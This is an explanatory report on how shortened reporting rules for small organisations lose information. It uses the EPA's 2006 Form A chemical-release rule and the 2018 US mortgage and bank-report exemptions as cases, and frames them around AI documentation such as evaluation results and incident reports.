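# What Safety Information Is Lost When AI Documentation Is Simplified

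## How lighter rules for small organisations work, and what AI records contain

AI documentation describes how a developer built an AI system, what data went into it, how it performed in tests, and what went wrong once people were using it. Regulators, customers and outside researchers rely on these records because they can rarely inspect the system itself. Writing them takes staff time, and lawmakers and companies have started to shorten them, most of all for smaller developers. Since 1980, United States federal agencies have also shortened reports on chemical releases, mortgage lending, hazardous waste, company accounts, workplace injuries and medical devices.

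### The Regulatory Flexibility Act

Much of that shortening goes back to the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 19 September 1980. Congress found that uniform federal rules had imposed legal, accounting and consulting costs on small organisations that were too high for their means, even though those organisations might not have caused the problems the rules addressed. Agencies should therefore try "to fit regulatory and informational requirements to the scale" of those they regulate, according to the statute's text in *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, from the US Small Business Administration (SBA) Office of Advocacy. The Act protects "small entities", meaning small businesses as the SBA defines them, independent non-profits that do not dominate their field, and local governments with fewer than 50,000 residents.

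An agency that proposes a rule must publish an initial regulatory flexibility analysis. The agency must explain why it is acting and on what legal basis, estimate how many small entities the rule will affect, describe the reporting and record-keeping involved, including the professional skills needed to prepare the reports, and list overlapping federal rules. It must also discuss alternatives that would cost small entities less and still meet the objectives of the underlying statute. The Act gives four examples: different reporting duties or timetables for small entities, simpler or consolidated requirements, performance standards (which set a limit without prescribing equipment) in place of design standards, and exemption from all or part of the rule. The agency must publish a second analysis with the final rule, explaining why it chose one alternative and rejected the others. It can skip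 both analyses if its head certifies, with a factual basis, that the rule will have a "significant economic impact" on few small entities.

None of this obliges an agency to pick the lighter option. *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), describes the Act as encouraging tiers without requiring them, and courts treat the analyses as purely procedural. However, the required contents cover the burden of reporting more fully than its uses. The agency must count small entities and describe their paperwork, but it doesn't have to cover who reads the reports or what they decide with them. Lost uses of the data are considered only because an alternative must still accomplish the statute's objectives.

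For its first sixteen years, the Act barred courts from reviewing whether agencies had complied. Congress concluded that agencies were too often ignoring it, and in 1996 passed the Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act, which let small entities sue. The 1996 law also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, to convene a review panel and take advice from small-entity representatives before publishing the initial analysis. It required agencies to write compliance guides and allowed them to waive some fines. Because only small entities can sue under the Act, an agency considering a shorter reporting form can be sued under it by those who would have to file the longer form, but a town that would lose information about a factory's emissions has to rely on another law.

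### Where agencies draw the line

Economists use "tiering" to mean setting lighter requirements for smaller firms than for larger ones (Brock and Evans, 1985, *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*). Agencies have also used criteria other than firm size. *A Critical Guide to the Regulatory Flexibility Act* (Verkuil, 1982) lists tiers by degree of risk, ability to comply, location and federal funding, and cites a government count that had found 190 examples of tiering across 26 agencies by 1981.

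Most tiers are based on the size of the organisation, measured by its staff, revenue or assets. Others are based on the volume of the activity, regardless of the organisation's size. *Does Size Matter?*, a 2004 article by the law professor Steven Bradford on the economics of exemptions, gives the example of share offerings, where a company selling no more than $1 million of securities could avoid registration if it met some other conditions. Federal hazardous waste rules likewise sort sites by the weight of waste they produce. Tiers can also be based on the hazard. For example, the use of summary reports for medical devices depends on the kind of device and malfunction, not the manufacturer's size.

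Headcount is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. Volume is a better guide, but a pound of one chemical can do far more damage than a pound of another. Hazard tiers are best in principle, but the agency must already know what is hazardous, and it learns that partly from the reports it is considering cutting.

The definition of "small" also varies. Keefe, Gates and Talley (2005), in *Criteria Used to Define a Small Business in Determining Thresholds*, found no single definition across federal policy areas, so the same firm can be small under one rule and large under another. Small businesses can also be the great majority of businesses. Verkuil reports that, by the SBA's definitions of the time, they made up about 98 per cent of non-farm businesses and produced 39 per cent of national output.

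### The argument over exemptions

The case for lighter rules rests on fixed costs. A firm has to read a rule, work out whether it applies, design a form and train somebody to fill it in, and this takes about as long for five employees as for five hundred. Bradford models this with a simple formula. Let S be the size of the regulated activity, F the fixed cost of complying, *a* the extra cost per unit and *b* the benefit per unit. The rule costs F + *a*S and yields *b*S, so it costs more than it yields wherever S is less than F / (*b* − *a*). If, to use invented figures, compliance costs $10,000 plus $10 a unit and each unit regulated prevents $30 of harm, the rule costs more than the harm it prevents below 500 units, even if it is well worth having for the industry as a whole.

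Bradford's survey of the evidence mostly supports the premise. One estimate he cites put federal compliance costs in 2000 at $6,975 per employee for firms with fewer than twenty staff, 60 per cent more than for larger firms. Such figures may be biased, because firms answering cost surveys have a motive to exaggerate and agencies forecasting the cost of their own rules have a motive to understate it.

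The later study *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2013) used census data on American manufacturers and found that larger plants and firms spend more on pollution control per unit of economic activity. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* found that the share of a firm's wage bill spent on compliance tasks peaks at around 500 employees, where it is about 47 per cent higher than in the smallest firms. *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, in The Regulatory Review, attributes this pattern to fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement. These findings do not refute the fixed-cost argument, since small firms may appear to have low compliance costs because agencies already exempt them or leave them alone, a problem Bradford had noticed in older studies.

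Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, made the opposing case in a 1998 article, *Small Is Not Beautiful*. He argued that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation exists to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Shapiro and Goodwin (2013) make the same argument in *Distorting the Interests of Small Business*, a paper for an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, partly because an obscure firm has little reputation to lose and one with little money is hardly worth suing. Dry cleaning, for example, is a common source of toxic pollutants, and Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) suggests that the environment might do better with four or five national chains than with tens of thousands of small shops.

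How far the claim holds depends on what counts as small. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, studied workplace deaths, which people had long thought more common at small sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief*, they found fewer deaths at sites belonging to small businesses than at sites of the same size belonging to medium-sized companies. A rule that treats small sites and small firms alike may target the wrong one.

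Bradford replies to Pierce that extra harm per unit moves the threshold but doesn't eliminate it, because a firm that does almost nothing can cause almost no harm yet still pays the whole fixed cost. The mathematics is right, but the result is modest, since the threshold might be tiny. Bradford also concedes that the case for exemptions becomes ambiguous once the cost of running them is included.

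Exemptions also change how firms behave. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that harmful work can move to exempt firms. In his model, raising the threshold leads some regulated firms to shrink until they fall below it, where they produce less but do more harm per unit. The net effect can be good or bad, so high compliance costs do not by themselves justify a higher threshold. Verkuil describes a federal programme in the 1970s that sold cheaper crude oil to "small" refineries. Of 38 refineries built between 1974 and 1977, 37 were under the programme's limit of 40,000 barrels a day, although the smallest technically efficient size was 175,000.

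Most of this debate concerns regulation in general, such as rules on wages, emission limits and safety equipment. Reporting rules are a little different, because a small firm's record can be as valuable as a large firm's. Somebody who lives beside a small plating shop needs to know what is in its tanks as much as the neighbour of a large one does. Firm size is an even weaker guide to a record's value in software, where a company of twenty people can supply a system that millions use. Shapiro and Goodwin propose compliance-assistance offices and subsidised loans, which would help small firms without removing anything from their records.

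### Five ways to lose information

Agencies often keep a full form, the complete report, but let organisations in a lighter tier file a short form or nothing. Information is lost in one of five ways, and a single reform can involve several of them. The examples are invented.

- Missing register entry: the regulator does not know that the organisation or system exists. A workshop with six staff no longer has to register its solvent tanks, and the fire crew that answers a call there brings the wrong foam.
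- Dropped field: the report still arrives, with one item gone. A hospital's form loses the box for the patient's age, and nobody notices that an infusion pump fails mostly with infants.
- Summary in place of records: totals or averages replace the separate cases. A manufacturer reports forty brake failures in a quarter, and the engineer reading the total cannot see that thirty of them happened in freezing weather.
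- Unchecked statement: the regulator accepts an organisation's own assurance without an outside check. A dam owner certifies every year that the spillway gate works, and no inspector has ever watched it open.
- Report kept from the public: the regulator holds the information, and outsiders who could use it do not. A water company sends its lead readings to the state, and parents at the school with the worst reading never see them.

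A reduced record can leave a blind spot, meaning a hazard that the regulator could have seen with the full record but not with the reduced one. Dropping an item that nobody used creates no blind spot, so it matters a great deal who read the record.

The share of information lost also depends on what is counted. Suppose 10,000 factories release 100 million pounds of chemicals a year, and an agency lets the 3,000 smallest, which release one million pounds between them, file a form without quantities. The national total then omits 1 per cent of releases, but the agency no longer has quantities for 30 per cent of factories. In a town whose only factory is one of the 3,000, residents have no figures for what it releases. The loss matters little to an analyst following the national trend, but a planner choosing a site for a nursery needs the missing figures. The 1 per cent figure comes from the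 last year of full reports, and once those stop, the agency has no easy way to find out whether the small factories' share has grown.

### The four AI records

Technical documentation is the file in which an AI developer records how it built and tested a system and what the system is for. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to write this file before the system goes on sale. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The public seldom sees the file, but regulators can demand it, and for some products an outside assessor reads it first, to help decide whether the system may go on the market and stay there. After an accident, investigators use the file to work out which component failed and whether the provider had foreseen the problem.

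Training data records describe the source of the material a model learned from, when and how the developer collected it, who labelled it, and what the developer filtered out. The team that assembles the data writes them. Other engineers at the company read them, as do businesses that build on the model, regulators, and authors who want to know whether the developer used their work. The records help people judge whether a system suits those it will be used on. A hospital, for example, would want to know if a skin-cancer classifier had learned almost entirely from images of pale skin. The records also help a developer decide whether to remove dangerous material before training, such as laboratory instructions for growing a pathogen, and they let a tester check whether test questions leaked into the data and inflated the model's scores.

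Evaluation results describe what a model did under test, including tests of whether it can help with a cyberattack or will deceive its users. The developer's staff run most of these tests, and outside assessors run some. Developers usually publish a selection of the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Executives use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions, and customers and government testing bodies use them to judge whether that decision was sound. A score is of little use to any of them without the test conditions, because a model that fails a hacking task on one attempt may succeed if given ten attempts or better tools.

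Incident reports are written after release, when a system has caused harm or nearly done so. The provider, a company that uses the system, an affected person or a journalist may write one. Regulators read them to decide whether to order a fix, restrict a use or take the product off the market. Other developers have reason to read them too, because many products run on the same few underlying models, and a failure in one may also happen in another. To check for this, developers need to know which model and version was involved, what the user was trying to do, and what the system did.

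## The short form for toxic chemical releases

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public EPA database of the toxic chemicals that American industrial sites release each year. It grew out of a 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a Union Carbide pesticide plant leaked methyl isocyanate and killed about 4,000 people. A month later, Americans learned that the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, had leaked the same chemical at least 28 times. Another leak there in 1985 sent dozens of people to the hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which requires companies to report such releases and EPA to publish the reports. This history appears in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

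### Form R and Form A

A site has to report if it belongs to a listed industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. Sites with fewer employees don't appear in the inventory, whatever they release. For most chemicals the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the site makes or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in some other way. In 2006 the list had 581 chemicals and 30 chemical categories.

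The full form is Form R, and a site files one for each chemical. It lists how many pounds went into the air, each named river or stream, underground wells and landfill, and how many pounds the site sent elsewhere, with each recipient's address. It also gives the largest quantity on the site at any time that year, how the site made its estimates, and any amount that escaped in an accident. Since the 1991 reports, companies have also had to state how much they recycled, treated or burned for energy.

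The short form, Form A, gives the same site details as the long form and names the chemical, but leaves out quantities. EPA created it in 1994, partly in response to a petition from the SBA's Office of Advocacy, according to EPA's *TRI Reporting Forms Modification Rule*. Starting with the 1995 reports, a site could file Form A for a chemical if it had handled no more than a million pounds of the chemical that year and no more than 500 pounds had ended up as waste, counting everything the site released, treated, recycled, burned or sent away.

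Form A omits some fields but keeps the site and the chemical on the register. EPA calls it a "range report" because anyone who knows the eligibility rule can infer that the amount is between zero and 500 pounds. EPA used the midpoint, 250 pounds, in its own database. A fire crew can still learn from a Form A that a chemical is on the premises, but not how much.

EPA sets the tier by volume, separately for each chemical. A large refinery can therefore file Form A for a solvent it barely uses and Form R for everything else, while a small plating shop with 600 pounds of waste has to file Form R.

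### The rule of December 2006

In the early 2000s the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal rules and paperwork, urged EPA to reduce the reporting burden further. EPA began in July 2005 by removing items that it could get from its other databases or that people seldom used. In October 2005 it proposed to raise the Form A limit for most chemicals from 500 to 5,000 pounds. It also considered letting sites report every other year but dropped the idea after members of Congress, state attorneys general and researchers objected.

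EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006), a compromise on the proposal, let a site file Form A for an ordinary chemical with up to 5,000 pounds of total waste if it released no more than 2,000 pounds of that. This raised the limit on releases fourfold and the limit on total waste tenfold.

The rule also allowed sites to use Form A for persistent toxic chemicals for the first time. These chemicals, such as lead and mercury, stay in the environment for a long time and build up in body tissue. EPA had refused to allow this in 1999 because these chemicals matter even in small amounts and it thought Form A gave too little information for meaningful analysis. The 2006 rule allowed it only where the site had released none of the chemical and had recycled, burned or treated no more than 500 pounds. Dioxins remained excluded. The public lost far less information from this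 change than from the increase for ordinary chemicals, since a reader of such a Form A could infer that releases were zero.

### How 0.14 per cent of the pounds can be 28 per cent of the reports

EPA estimated that if every eligible site switched to Form A, the inventory would lose the details of 5.7 million pounds of releases, or 0.14 per cent of the national total. It concluded that the data would remain useful to the public.

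GAO instead counted the Form Rs that would have qualified for Form A under the new limits. In the data for 2005, the latest then available, it found 22,193, or 28 per cent of the roughly 79,000 Form Rs filed that year. Another 11,000 or so reports were already on Form A. Some 3,565 sites could have switched all their reports to Form A and stopped giving any quantities.

Both figures can be right because a few large sites account for most of the pounds. For example, a hypothetical state might have three counties, where every eligible report covers 700 pounds of releases and no other waste.

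| County | Form Rs filed | Pounds released | Form Rs that could become Form As | Pounds no longer itemised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 8 | 2,400,000 | 0 | 0 |
| River | 6 | 97,200 | 1 | 700 |
| Hill | 4 | 2,800 | 4 | 2,800 |
| Whole state | 18 | 2,500,000 | 5 (28%) | 3,500 (0.14%) |

The state loses the figures from 28 per cent of its reports, including all of those for Hill County, though these reports cover only 0.14 per cent of the pounds released statewide. Hill County's residents can tell from the four Form As only that releases there totalled between zero and 8,000 pounds. If each site doubled its releases to 1,400 pounds the next year, the forms would look the same.

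GAO found 64 real counties across 28 states in Hill County's position. In more than 1,700 counties, residents could lose the details for at least one chemical. A petroleum storage terminal in Los Angeles County, for example, could have stopped reporting quantities. It had reported releasing 13 chemicals into the air, including benzene, each in amounts under 2,000 pounds. Because the limit applies to each chemical separately, a site like that could release up to 26,000 pounds in total without reporting any quantities.

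EPA had a legal reason to count in pounds. The 1986 Act lets it change the reporting thresholds only if the reports still cover a "substantial majority" of total releases of each chemical. A rule can pass that test easily and still leave a county without data, because the test doesn't depend on where the releases happen.

In *Environmental Right-to-Know*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, Stephenson (2007) added that sites in the inventory are more likely to be near minority and low-income communities, so these communities were likely to lose more information than others. EPA had asserted that the rule would not affect these communities disproportionately, but had not explained a key assumption behind that claim.

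GAO's 28 per cent is a generous upper limit. About 10,500 of the 22,193 reports already qualified for Form A under the old limits, and companies had filed Form R anyway. The rule made about 11,700 more reports eligible, or 15 per cent of the total. Companies had used Form A for only 54 per cent of eligible reports. At that rate, the rule would have removed the details from about 6,300 reports, or 8 per cent. The number might have been higher, because companies are less likely to use Form A when they still have to file Form R for other chemicals, and the new limits let many sites switch completely.

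Some companies preferred the full form because they wanted to show off their pollution control, or because they used it to track their own materials. A company that released 100 pounds might also avoid the short form so that its neighbours wouldn't think it had released 2,000.

GAO finished its work before EPA had published any data collected under the new rule. GAO therefore showed what people could no longer look up, but did not identify any leak or illness that anyone had missed as a result.

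### Who used the figures

Many groups used the inventory. EPA's air office used it to fill gaps in its national inventory of emissions, and another EPA office combined it with toxicity and census data to estimate where releases posed the greatest health risk. The tax authorities used it to find companies that owed a tax on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Labour unions used it to argue for safer working conditions. In Wisconsin, an environmental board of the Oneida tribe used it to persuade tribal leaders to look for cleaner ways of making paper.

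GAO also surveyed the officials who coordinate the programme in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and all 51 replied. Thirty-eight used the data to answer questions from the public, 31 compared it with other databases, and 17 used it to choose sites for other environmental inspections. Ohio, for example, checked companies' reports against their air, water and waste records to look for violations. A few states did little or nothing with the reports.

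The higher limit would have harmed some of these uses more than others. Colorado had used the inventory to find its 40 largest polluters and enlist them in a programme to cut emissions, which it could have done just as well without the small reports. The change would have most harmed people comparing neighbourhoods or following one site from year to year. A committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board warned in July 2006 that it would make the data hard to compare over time and between sites, and would hamper research on where releases affect health.

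The state coordinators were more divided than the critics. Twenty-three of them expected the higher limit for ordinary chemicals to harm the information available to the public, 15 expected no effect, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

### How the higher limit got past EPA's own reviewers

Under EPA's internal procedure for writing rules, a working group from several offices analyses the options, and senior staff from across the agency then review the draft. The working group on this rule had considered raising the Form A limit for ordinary chemicals, but by April 2005 it had dropped the idea because of the damage it would do to the inventory. It went forward with two options for persistent toxic chemicals and a third that would have let a site file a brief statement in alternate years if its releases had changed little.

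Slides at a briefing for the EPA Administrator listed raising the limit to 5,000 pounds for ordinary chemicals as OMB's preferred option. The Administrator then ordered staff to speed up the work, to meet a commitment to OMB to reduce the burden by the end of 2006. On 29 June 2005 senior officials from across EPA approved a draft that contained only the working group's options. Management added the 5,000-pound limit afterwards, and the offices that relied on the data had no chance to comment on it. Staff finished the economic analysis, which put no value on the information that people would lose, just before the Administrator signed the proposal on 21 September.

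EPA received about 122,000 public comments, many of them duplicates, and 99 per cent did not support the rule. The attorneys general of 12 states argued that it was unlawful, which EPA denied. EPA then analysed the local effects and capped releases at 2,000 pounds. The comments thus partly made up for what the internal review had failed to do, but only after EPA had committed itself to a higher limit.

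### What companies saved

EPA estimated the saving at about $5.9 million a year, or 3 per cent of the hours that companies spent on the inventory. Stephenson calculated that this was less than $900 per site. The saving was small partly because a company has to calculate its waste before it knows whether it qualifies for Form A. The official estimates were about 30 hours for a Form R on an ordinary chemical and about 20 for a Form A.

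GAO thought even this was too high. The estimate of the time needed to complete Form R came from a 1998 survey of 18 sites. EPA staff had said that adding more recent responses would halve it, and an internal memo included the complaint that "OMB is outcome-oriented". A contractor timed each item on the form and arrived at a much lower figure still. Using that figure would have cut the projected saving by a quarter.

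OMB replied that it had set the official estimates in 2002 and 2003, well before anyone discussed the rule with it. It had approved a 59 per cent cut in the estimated burden, less than the 73 per cent EPA had requested. OMB also noted that most of the experts who reviewed the contractor's work thought the contractor had overrated the experience of a typical site and so understated the time required. The objection is fair, and the true saving is uncertain. Supporters of the rule said it would matter most to small sites, and EPA agreed that some of them might find it worthwhile.

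However, EPA already had a way to save companies time without reducing the data available to the public. It had been giving them free software, called TRI-ME, that worked out whether they had to report and guided them through the forms. EPA estimated that the software had cut the hours spent filling in and submitting the forms by about 15 per cent. That was worth $11.7 million a year, twice the saving from the 2006 rule.

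### The replies and the reversal

EPA defended the rule mainly as an incentive. A site just over the limits would have a reason to cut its releases to qualify for the shorter form, and a site using a persistent toxic chemical would have a reason to release none. EPA also pointed out that no site could stop reporting altogether, and that it had done local analyses before the final rule.

GAO responded with the example of a site that released 100 pounds of a chemical and treated another 400. The site could file Form A under the old limit. Under the new one, it could stop treating the 400 pounds, release all 500, and still file Form A. EPA had more than ten years of experience with Form A but had not studied whether the incentive to cut outweighed the freedom to release more.

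OMB argued that it was not improper to propose an idea that EPA had discussed publicly since 2002, and that only the final rule mattered. GAO agreed that the idea was old but objected that EPA had never properly weighed the savings to companies against the loss to communities, even in the final rule.

GAO had asked EPA to carry out that analysis, and EPA refused, saying it had already done all that was necessary. GAO then suggested that Congress consider reversing the change. Congress reversed it in the Omnibus Appropriations Act, which became law on 11 March 2009. The following month EPA restored the limit of 500 pounds of total waste and again barred Form A for persistent toxic chemicals (*Toxics Release Inventory Form A Eligibility Revisions*). The higher limits had applied to two rounds of reports, those due in July 2007 and July 2008. Where a company used the wider option in those years,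 the inventory has a range instead of a quantity.

Form A is still in use, and EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), which covers reports for 2025, still includes the alternate threshold. In a 2025 paperwork statement, EPA defended the short form by saying that it tells the agency and the public each year that a site has a certain chemical. EPA is also still adding chemicals to the list. In February 2026 it added another of the PFAS, a family of very long-lasting industrial chemicals (EPA, 2026).

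## Shorter reports for small mortgage lenders and small banks

In 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which shortened two kinds of financial report. It let small mortgage lenders leave most of the newest items out of their annual loan registers, and let banks with less than $5 billion in assets file shorter quarterly accounts. Both changes removed a larger share of the national data than the 0.14 per cent of reported pounds that EPA expected to lose from the chemical inventory, but they seem to have hidden less from the people who used the data.

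### What mortgage lenders report

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires many lenders to report every application for a home loan, including those they turn down. Each application is one line in a register, which lists the loan amount, the outcome and the home's census tract (a neighbourhood of about 4,000 people). Congress added the applicant's race, sex and income in 1989 so that regulators could look for discrimination. The register is the only public source of loan-by-loan mortgage data for the whole country, and it covers about 90 per cent of mortgage lending, according to GAO's *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (2021).

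After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress asked for more detail. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which runs the register, raised the number of items from 21 to 48, starting with the 2018 data. The new items include the applicant's age and credit score, the interest rate, the reasons for a refusal, and the applicant's debts compared with their income and with the value of the home.

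If a bank turned down 30 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of white ones, a regulator using the old register could see the difference but not whether the two groups had similar credit scores and debts. Three regulators told GAO that the old data had sometimes led them to wrongly mark a lender as a high risk for discrimination. Others also used the new items, including New York's attorney general, who compared the interest rates and credit scores of Black and white owners of manufactured homes.

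Associations of small banks and credit unions complained that the new items were a burden, so the 2018 law let an insured bank or credit union leave out 26 of the 27 new items, all except age, if it had made fewer than 500 loans in each of the two previous years. The threshold applies separately to closed-end loans, which are ordinary mortgages for a fixed sum, and open-end lines of credit, which let the owner borrow against the home as needed. A bank can therefore qualify for one type and not the other. Lenders that are not banks or credit unions never qualify, nor do banks with poor ratings for serving their communities.

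### How much data went missing

The 2018 law also required GAO to measure the effect. GAO's auditors counted how often lenders had entered the code for "exempt" in the 2018 and 2019 registers, using 15 data fields that cover 10 of the 26 optional items. They chose fields where a lender must pick from a fixed list, so that they would not mistake a blank for an exemption. This made the count reliable but left out some of the items that regulators most wanted, such as the interest rate and the debt-to-income ratio. The losses for those items may have been different, because lenders can use the code for some items and fill in others.

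Lenders withheld 3 per cent of the data in both years. The 2,494 lenders that used the exemption at least once in 2019 were 45 per cent of the lenders in the register but made only 5 per cent of the loans. The 25 largest lenders made 36 per cent.

Local losses were also mostly small. At least 91 per cent of the data was available in 65,103 of the 72,951 census tracts, and less than 51 per cent in only 97. Losses were greatest in rural areas and places with few loans. Among tracts with 50 or fewer loans in 2019, 18 per cent had less than 91 per cent of the data available, compared with 4 per cent of tracts with more than 150 loans.

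GAO found no sign that the exemption led to more missing data for borrowers of any particular race, ethnicity or income level. In 2019 the register had 96.7 per cent of the new data for non-Hispanic white borrowers and 98.6 per cent for non-Hispanic Black borrowers. The figure ranged from 97.2 to 97.5 per cent across four income groups.

At least 37 per cent of the lenders that qualified for the exemption on their closed-end loans filled in some of the new items anyway. If they had not, the missing share would have been about 6 per cent instead of 3. No regulator had formally studied why. CFPB officials thought that some lenders with close to 500 loans reported everything to be safe, and other regulators suggested that some had found it easier not to change their systems halfway through 2018. If that was the reason, voluntary reporting would probably decline, and it did fall by about four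 percentage points in 2019.

### The field that regulators needed to check the exemption

One of the 26 optional items is whether a loan is an open-end line of credit. Regulators need this field to apply the two 500-loan thresholds, because they can't count the loans of each type without it. Yet 42 per cent of the lenders in the 2019 register entered the exemption code in that field for every loan.

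Suppose a bank reports 700 loans a year and marks the loan type as exempt for all of them. If 350 were mortgages and 350 were credit lines, the bank qualified for both exemptions. If 600 were mortgages, it should have reported full details for those 600. The entries in the loan type field would be the same in both cases.

Regulators can sometimes work around the gap. A bank with fewer than 500 loans in total qualifies whatever the mix. However, GAO could not determine eligibility for 19 per cent of lenders in 2018 or 6 per cent in 2019, even for closed-end loans alone. Some of this problem was temporary, because eligibility depends on the two previous years and lenders did not report the type of loan before 2018. Other records were little help, since banks' quarterly reports don't give the number of loans made in a year and credit unions' reports include loans that don't belong in the register.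 Examiners can ask a lender for the figures, but CFPB officials said that checking all of their lenders this way would take too much staff time.

Lenders' claims to be exempt thus often went unchecked, and some were wrong. GAO found 89 lenders that had probably used the code improperly, because they were not banks or credit unions. CFPB staff began contacting them to ask for corrected data. These cases were easy to find because a lender's type is on record. A bank that had made too many loans to qualify would be much harder to spot.

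GAO suggested that Congress make this one field mandatory for everyone, which the CFPB said it had no power to do itself. Congress had not acted by February 2026, according to GAO's follow-up. The CFPB adopted another recommendation, and in 2021 and 2022 it sent the other regulators a report to help them identify which lenders qualified.

### Lenders that report nothing

The 3 per cent figure covers only lenders that file a register. A lender with very few loans, very few assets or no office in a metropolitan area doesn't have to file one. In 2018, 58 per cent of the lenders that made closed-end mortgages were fully exempt. The registers still included 88 per cent of the loans, because the exempt lenders were mostly very small.

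The other 12 per cent of loans have no entries in the register, so the public can't see the borrower's race or income, the location of the home, or how many applicants the lender refused. This is a much bigger loss than 3 per cent of the newer fields. The finding that the partial exemption did not affect some groups more than others does not apply to these loans.

From 2018 a lender was exempt from reporting closed-end loans if it had made fewer than 25 in either of the two previous years. The CFPB raised this threshold to 100 on 1 July 2020. It also lowered the threshold for credit lines from 500 to 200, effective January 2022, which brought more of them into the register. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for fair lending, and several other groups sued. In September 2022 a federal court threw out the increase to 100 because of flaws in the CFPB's cost-benefit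 analysis, and the threshold for closed-end loans went back to 25.

A separate exemption for small banks depends on their assets, and its threshold rises with inflation. For 2026 it covers banks with $59 million or less in assets, according to the CFPB's *Home mortgage disclosure Regulation C adjustment asset size exemption threshold*. In March 2026 President Trump ordered the CFPB to consider raising the threshold for "smaller banks", which the White House's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* defines as those with less than $100 billion in assets. The order doesn't say what the new threshold should be.

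*Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), written by lawyers, expresses doubt that the CFPB could change this threshold by regulation. It also notes a concern on the other side of the debate, that people could combine the public register with other data to identify individual borrowers. The change was not among the mortgage items that Financial Services Perspectives (2026) described from the CFPB's list of planned rules. The list was published in July 2026 but was current only to January, two months before the order.

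### Why the mortgage exemption hid less than the chemical one

The chemical figures in the table are upper limits on what companies could stop reporting, whereas the mortgage figures show what lenders actually withheld.

| | Chemical releases, 2006 rule | Mortgages, 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| National share lost | 0.14% of pounds released | 3% of the new data |
| Share of reports or loans | Up to 28% of long forms | Lenders making 5% of loans |
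| Places hit hardest | 64 counties could lose every quantity | 97 census tracts lost about half of the new data or more |
| What remained | Site, chemical and a range | The older items and the borrower's age |

The two cases differ mainly because most neighbourhoods have many lenders. If a suburb's credit union leaves out credit scores, records from the national banks and online lenders that also serve the area still give a good picture of lending there. When a chemical plant stops reporting quantities, other factories' reports can't fill the gap, because its neighbours want to know about that plant.

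The mortgage lenders' short form also kept more of the information people wanted than Form A did. It had a separate line for each application, with the applicant's race and income and the lender's decision. A researcher could still find out that a bank was refusing most applicants in one district, although not always why. Form A left out the quantity of the chemical, which was the main reason people read the report.

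The two cases look more alike in remote places. A rural tract with a few loans from one small bank can lose most of the new data, much as a county with one factory can lose all its figures. Many lenders that report nothing are also rural, so some places lack those lenders' data as well as the data left out of shorter reports.

As with the chemical reports, the loss looks larger when counted another way. Lenders that did not use the exemption account for 95 per cent of the loans in the register, which is the relevant count for somebody studying a neighbourhood. But 45 per cent of lenders did use it, and that count matters more to a regulator deciding which banks to examine for discrimination. For those lenders, the regulator may have little more than the pre-2018 items, which produced false alarms. A small bank that treats its applicants fairly could therefore face an examination that credit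 score data would have prevented.

### The short quarterly report for small banks

Every insured bank in the United States sends regulators a Call Report each quarter, with its balance sheet, income, loans, deposits and capital. Regulators use it to monitor banks between examinations, to decide what examiners should look at, and to set the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share this work, and by law they must review the report every five years and remove items they no longer need.

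Before creating a short form, the agencies ran nine surveys, beginning in July 2015, that asked data users at the banking regulators about each item. Staff who thought an item was essential had to explain what they used it for, how often they needed it and from which banks. The agencies could then keep the item, drop it, collect it less often or require it only from larger banks. EPA had not consulted its data users in this way before it proposed the 5,000-pound limit.

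The surveys covered only officials. Economists, investors and journalists also use Call Reports, but they could comment only after the agencies published a draft. An item that matters only in a rare kind of crisis might also rate poorly in such a survey, because few respondents would have used it recently.

The short form, FFIEC 051, came into use in March 2017 for banks with less than $1 billion in assets and no foreign offices. It had about 950 fewer items than the form most of these banks had been filing, a cut of roughly 40 per cent. Many of the dropped items concerned activities that are rare at small banks, such as trading in derivatives or packaging loans into securities. In their place, the agencies added a short supplement where a bank says whether it does these things and, if so, gives a few totals. Regulators lost the detail but could still see which small banks were involved in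 these activities. The agencies also reduced the reporting of some remaining items to once or twice a year.

The 2018 law raised the size limit from $1 billion to $5 billion, as American Banker's *How the new reg relief law could help credit unions* reported at the time. The agencies implemented the change in September 2019 and cut the number of items in the first and third quarters by about a further 37 per cent. A bank still can't use the short form if it operates abroad or if regulators class it as "large" or "highly complex", according to Finley (2026) of FinPro, a consultancy that works with small banks.

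The relief was modest. FinPro (2026) quoted an earlier guide in which the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the small banks' association, complained that the deleted items "did not apply to most community banks". Most of the banks FinPro surveyed said they already had systems for producing the report and that it was not a large burden. The agencies had therefore removed many items that were easy to report as well as safe to drop. Removing the items that take small banks the most time would save more time, but regulators are more likely to need those.

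### Uninsured deposits and the bank failures of 2023

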